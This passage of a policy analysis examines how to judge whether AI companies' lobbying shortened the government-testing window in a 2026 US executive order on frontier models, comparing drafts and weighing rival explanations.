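| Coverage | Models that pass a classified hacking test | Models above 10²⁵ operations, or that the Commission designates | Models that developers choose to share |
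| Legal force | Voluntary | The Act is binding, the code voluntary | Voluntary |

A developer that sells worldwide has to plan for the American, British and European arrangements at once. Northfield could notify the Commission in March, open an account for American testers on September 1 and, if the American government didn't object, give AISI access the same day. The American and British tests could overlap with the outside evaluation that the European code requires. Northfield could use one evaluation for more than one purpose if the testers were qualified, independent and free to share their results. Classified American findings would be the hardest to reuse, so European officials might have to rely on a second set of tests for the hacking skills that most worry American officials.

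## How to tell whether lobbying changed the rules

Officials in Washington, California, New York and Brussels all softened rules after companies objected, but they might have made some of those changes anyway. Lobbying influences a rule only to the extent that the rule differs from the one officials would have adopted without lobbying. Nobody can observe that other rule, so every estimate of influence depends on a guess about it.

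A company can get what it wants without having any influence. After trade associations objected to quarterly reports in 2024, the whole reporting duty disappeared, but an election was the cause. Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015), in *Interest group success in the European Union*, call this possibility "luck" and claim to measure only success, not influence. Lobbying can also change the rules when a company doesn't get what it asked for. Suppose officials were going to ask Northfield, the invented developer, for 120 days with its model. Northfield lobbies for 14 and ends up with 90. It seems to have lost, but its lobbying cut the period by 30 days.

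Any guess about what the rules would have been without lobbying also depends on whose lobbying is left out. In May 2026 companies were asking for a shorter window, while Steve Bannon and other conservatives were asking for compulsory tests. If nobody had lobbied, the June order might have looked much as it does now, but if only the companies had not lobbied, it might have been stricter. Egerod and Junk argue that every stage of lobbying involves such competition, because a lobbyist who succeeds puts those with the opposite goal at a disadvantage.

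### Comparing drafts

One way to estimate lobbying's influence is to compare the text before lobbying with the adopted version and look for changes that companies wanted. According to the Center for Progressive Reform, Simon Haeder and Susan Webb Yackee used plagiarism-detection software to compare the rules that agencies sent to OIRA, the White House office that reviews regulations, with the final versions. An earlier study of more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments, Yackee and Yackee (2006), found that comments from businesses influenced the final rules and other comments did not.

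Comparing drafts can lead researchers to credit lobbyists with changes that officials made for their own reasons. It can also miss influence. Studies of this kind have tended to find that business comments led to little meaningful change, but The Regulatory Review's *Business Intimidation in the Rulemaking Process* describes newer research into what companies do before an agency has proposed anything. A company that shaped the first draft has no need to change it later. And if a company persuades officials to keep a clause that others want to delete, the clause is the same in both drafts, so comparing them won't reveal the company's influence.

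Officials' explanations don't reliably show whether lobbying changed the rules. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies may cite a comment mainly to protect themselves in court.

### Measuring the distance from a request

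Researchers can also put each side's preferred outcome on a scale and measure how close the result came to it. *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür, 2008) describes a version that takes a group's distance from the government's initial position and subtracts its distance from the final one. If Northfield wants 14 days and officials move from 90 days to 30, its distance shrinks from 76 days to 16, giving it a score of 60.

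This method works even when all the lobbying is secret. But companies may misstate their goals for tactical reasons, and the score attributes the whole shift to them, whatever caused it. A simple count of successes also weights all issues equally. As Dür points out, a group that wins on only 20% of the issues may have won on all the ones it cares about.

The result also depends on what would happen if officials made no decision, which political scientists call the reversion point. In *Measuring lobbying success spatially*, Bernhagen, Dür and Marshall (2014) showed that estimates of success change when researchers account for this point. They used 70 interviews with European Commission officials, covering 112 policy issues. With data on 1,043 companies and other groups active on those issues, Dür and colleagues found that businesses did worse than citizen groups. Businesses mostly wanted to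 keep things as they were, while the Commission was proposing new regulation, so the best they could usually do was limit their losses.

### Reconstructing the decision

In process tracing, a researcher follows a decision step by step, asking what a company wanted, which officials it reached, how they responded and whether the text then changed. This works well when the requests are public, as they were when Anthropic asked for changes to California's SB 1047 a month before lawmakers made similar ones.

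Gaps in the record may lead a researcher to conclude wrongly that nothing happened. Interviews can fill some gaps, but lobbyists like to claim credit and officials like to deny being influenced. It is also hard to decide how much influence is a lot. Dür gives the example of an oil companies' forum that opposed a European compensation fund for oil spills. The fund was never set up, yet the case study concluded that the forum was not particularly influential because it had affected only technical questions. Researchers could disagree in a similar way about the number of days in the June order.

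Dür expects process tracing to underestimate influence and distance measures to overestimate it, and recommends combining them.

### The May draft and the signed order

The draft that Gizmodo published and the text in the Federal Register are nearly the same. These are the terms that matter most to developers:

| Term | May draft | June order |
|---|---|---|
| Government access | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
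| Commerce Department's part in the consultation | NIST's director | The Commerce Secretary, through NIST's director |
| End of the window | Release to trusted partners | Same |
| Who decides which models are covered | The NSA's director, after consulting others | Same |
| Taking part | Voluntary | Same |
| Mandatory licensing | Section 3 gives no authority for it | Same wording |

The lobbying firm BGR also counts the length of the window and the Commerce Secretary's role as the two notable differences between the draft and the signed order. Most of the other differences are editorial. For example, the draft numbered two consecutive items (ii), and the signed order corrects this.

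Companies are known to have asked for the shorter window, but none is known to have asked for the Commerce Secretary's role. That change may be a formality, since NIST is already part of the Commerce Department. If it had a purpose, it more likely came from Commerce than from the companies, because Commerce was competing with the intelligence agencies for control of testing.

The published draft is dated only "May XX, 2026", so the version Trump had on May 21 may have been slightly different. But a requirement that companies take part would have been a much larger difference.

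Several news reports described the draft as compulsory, although the review it proposed was already voluntary. The Record wrote of the "previously mandated 90 days", and The Next Web reported that a mandatory 90-day review had become a voluntary 30-day one. The Next Web also said that reporting requirements for developers had been softened, but the published draft has no such requirements. The reporters may have had earlier versions in mind, because in the spring officials had considered requiring access. Anyone who relied on these reports would wrongly conclude that the last two weeks of lobbying had made the review voluntary.

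### Credit for the no-licensing clause

Defense One (2026) presented the ban on licensing as part of the new version. A source told Axios that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council had pushed for it. But the May draft already contained the clause, word for word, so neither Sacks's call to Trump on May 21 nor the negotiations that followed can have added it.

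Sacks and Baasch may still have gotten the clause included earlier or protected it later. Comparing the two drafts can't show whether anyone tried to delete it at the end of May.

Even if lobbyists deserve full credit for it, the clause probably changed little in law, because the order would not have created a licensing system without it. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argues that the clause rejected the idea of an "FDA for AI", but that the same section created the basis for a mandatory system. To prevent such a system, lobbyists would have had to get the benchmark and the access procedure removed, but both stayed in.

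### How much of the request companies got

The window shrank from 90 days in the draft to 30. Some industry officials reportedly wanted 14 days, so the change covered 60 of the 76 days between the draft and their request, or 79%.

That would measure influence only if officials would have kept the 90-day window without the lobbying and companies really wanted 14 days. Officials may have written 90 to leave room for a compromise. Companies may have named 14 because asking for no window would have sounded unreasonable. The table shows how the result changes under different assumptions when the final window is 30 days.

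| Window without lobbying | What companies really wanted | Days removed by lobbying | Share of the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 14 days | 60 | 79% |
| 45 days | 14 days | 15 | 48% |
| 30 days | 14 days | 0 | 0% |
| 90 days | No window | 60 | 67% |
| 90 days | 30 days | 60 | 100% |

If the 90 days were an opening bid, the 79% overstates the effect of lobbying, perhaps by a lot. It also overstates the companies' success if they privately wanted no window. But as the last row shows, 79% is too low if companies asked for 14 days in the hope of getting 30, because they then got everything they wanted.

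The draft's 90 days and the 14 days the companies requested may not end at the same event. The draft's period ended at the release to trusted partners, while reports of the request don't specify an endpoint. If the companies meant 14 days before public release, and partners get a three-week head start, then the draft allowed 111 days before public release and the order allows 51. The window would have moved 60 of the 97 days between the draft and the request, or 62%.

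The length of the government's testing window is also a poor measure of how much it delays a launch, which is mostly what developers care about. If a developer runs its own 30 days of final checks during the government's tests, only the 90-day window delays the launch. Under that assumption, companies avoided as much delay as they would have with a 14-day window.

The scale also leaves out the earlier change from required to voluntary review, where lobbying may have had its largest effect.

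### Whether the industry won

Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quotes Politico's description of the order as "the AI industry's latest victory in its push to avert heavier federal oversight". Sacks's comment that the 30-day window was a "game changer" supports that view. But Politico also published an article with the opposite emphasis, *Trump's AI order is a blow against laissez-faire* (2026), in which former White House adviser Dean Ball called the shorter window a "very small" concession.

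BGR's Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, called the order a "minor win" for the industry. He thought Sacks had won the battle over the delay but "lost the war when practically the same document was signed anyway". The government still set the standard for covered models and had a say in who got early access, and many parts of the order that industry had complained about didn't change.

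Supporters of stricter rules were fairly pleased. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation told Politico that the White House had "exploded the Overton window", the range of policies that politicians consider acceptable. Bannon wanted compulsory tests but welcomed a written process, and promised to "eat the elephant one bite at a time". Saif Khan, who had advised the Biden administration, thought the voluntary tests were essentially what Biden had been doing. Industry groups worried that the rules would become stricter, as Bannon hoped. Caleb Max of the National Artificial Intelligence Association said that such rules "typically only get tighter, not looser".

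These people had reasons to describe the result as they did. An advocate who claims momentum may attract support, and a lobbying firm whose clients think the fight is over will lose business. They were also comparing the order with different alternatives. Developers gained 60 days compared with the May draft, and they kept the right to refuse, which they would have lost under the compulsory review officials considered in the spring. But they are worse off than they would be with no order, because they now face a request for up to 30 days of access, while CAISI had about a week with each of the two recent models for which its access time is public.

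For a company that wanted to be left alone, the best comparison is with having no order, and by that standard it lost. This resembles the European pattern in which businesses limit their losses from a new rule they would rather not have. OpenAI and Anthropic are harder to place because both reportedly supported voluntary vetting. For them, an order with a shorter window may have been better than either the draft or no order.

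### Regulatory capture

*Law Proofing the Future*, a legal paper from 2026, explains how regulation can come to reflect an industry's preferences without corruption. Companies have more resources than the general public and a greater interest in the rules. The paper argues that AI is especially vulnerable to this because the technology changes fast, companies know much more about it than regulators do, and a few companies hold most of the resources.

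If capture explains the American rules, they should move steadily towards what the leading companies want, even on matters where those companies have no special knowledge, and outsiders should have little chance to object. The August framework fits this fairly well, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google edited a draft together and companies outside the briefings still can't read the result. The June order fits less well, because a captured White House would have been unlikely to propose 90 days or to impose export controls on Anthropic ten days after the signing.

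A rule that suits an industry also isn't proof of capture, a point Tran and colleagues take from the political scientist Daniel Carpenter. For example, the exemption for open-weight models suited Nvidia and Meta, but the administration had its own reasons for wanting more American open models.

Companies can also shape what officials believe before anyone drafts a rule. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses at six Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024. It looks for common ideas about AI that rest on the industry's view of the public interest. This can show which ideas were widespread, but not whether a later rule would have been different without them. Comparing drafts would not reveal the industry's influence either if Trump had absorbed its view of competition with China long before May.

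Some advantages don't require any lobbying. *Structural lobbying power* (2026), a survey of interest group leaders in eight European political systems during the Covid-19 pandemic, found that larger organisations reported getting more of what they wanted even when they hardly lobbied. The survey relies on the leaders' own impressions, but officials might well have shortened the access window because AI companies matter so much to the economy, which would be a form of corporate power but not the influence of lobbying.

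*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that the technology industry has been "remarkably unlikely" in recent decades to seek rules that protect it from competition, and that large firms have instead used existing rules to their advantage. AI developers' requests in May for a shorter voluntary window are consistent with this, since a shorter window would not keep start-ups out of the market.

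### An exchange of expertise

Economists have long modelled lobbying either as a trade, in which a group offers politicians contributions in return for policies, or as a way of passing on expertise (*Delegation and Lobbying*, 2025). If expertise mattered most in 2026, companies should have won on technical points that officials could check, and failed where the companies knew no more than the government.

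Developers had a good technical argument about the window, because a model may be much weaker 90 days before launch than in its final version. The July request about A/B testing also depended on knowledge of how companies develop products. Officials kept Treasury's leading role despite an objection from the tech industry, which had no special knowledge of how to divide work between agencies.

Sacks's intervention fits this explanation badly, because his objections were mostly about China and future administrations, not about technical points such as unfinished models.

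Tran and colleagues tested a related theory, that companies overwhelm regulators with technical material, using public comments on AI policy. They collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information, and counted the sources that each comment cited. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters. Universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and legal sources. This is evidence against the theory, at least for public comments. The results are much less informative about the June order, which had no comment period. Companies may also keep their best information for private meetings, especially information about unreleased models.

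*Informational Lobbying*, a review of the research, puts 85% confidence in the claim that lobbying through expertise can change policy from what it would otherwise have been, and 80% in the claim that richer groups are generally no more successful than poorer ones. An American study of 98 issues, which Dür summarises, also found that a group's financial resources were a weak predictor of success. Anthropic's and OpenAI's rising lobbying budgets are therefore weak evidence that either company shortened the window.

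### Rivalry among companies

If rivalry drove the lobbying, companies should have split according to what they sell and how close they were to being covered by the rules, and each should have preferred rules that burdened its competitors more. They did split. OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly supported the voluntary system, while Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg reportedly opposed it. One government official told Axios that "everyone hates each other in the political tech space".

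Anthropic also had a particular reason to want common rules, which would have covered OpenAI too. Kahn notes that the White House blocked Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos, but didn't apply the same scrutiny when OpenAI expanded its programme for GPT-5.5, which was almost as capable.

The open-weight exemption and the joint edits to the August framework also fit the rivalry explanation, because they gave different advantages to different groups of developers. The cut to 30 days doesn't fit, since it helped every developer with a covered model. Rivalry therefore explains the confusion around the cancelled signing better than it explains the final 30-day figure.

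### The president, China and the agencies

Trump's own dislike of regulation is another possible cause. If he would have rejected 90 days anyway, Sacks and the companies changed little. But he disliked regulation just as much on May 20, when the White House was inviting executives to watch him sign, so something must have led him to refuse the next day. Sacks's call is the best-documented explanation, though Trump may also have paid close attention to the order only when he was about to sign it.

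Competition with China can explain why an argument about China persuaded Trump. But it had been a main theme of the administration's AI policy for more than a year, so it, too, can't by itself explain why he changed his mind on a particular morning.

Officials could also have arrived at 30 days without any influence from companies. According to NOTUS, their discussions centred on balancing the agencies' need to get ahead of the technology with the administration's wish to regulate lightly. Thirty days is a natural compromise between security officials who want three months and economic advisers who want as little time as possible. Conflict between agencies also best explains the Commerce Secretary's new role.

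The strongest evidence of the companies' influence is that Trump reportedly approved the order because he felt enough of the industry would accept a 30-day window. *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* attributes this to people familiar with the discussions. If they are right, he probably would not have signed an order with a window that all the companies rejected.

How much of this counts as lobbying depends partly on how one classifies Sacks. He was a venture capitalist who brought the industry's concerns to the president, but he also co-chaired a presidential advisory council and took part in the drafting. If he counts as a lobbyist, lobbying stopped the May draft and probably shortened the window, but if he counts as an adviser, much of the change came from inside the government and the companies' own share is smaller and less certain.

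Dated drafts from the weekend before the signing would help show how much the companies shaped the rules and how much officials did. If the text already had 30 days before anyone asked executives whether they would accept it, officials chose the number and the companies agreed to it. If the number fell from 90 to 60 and then to 30 as companies objected, their lobbying probably accounts for much more of the change.
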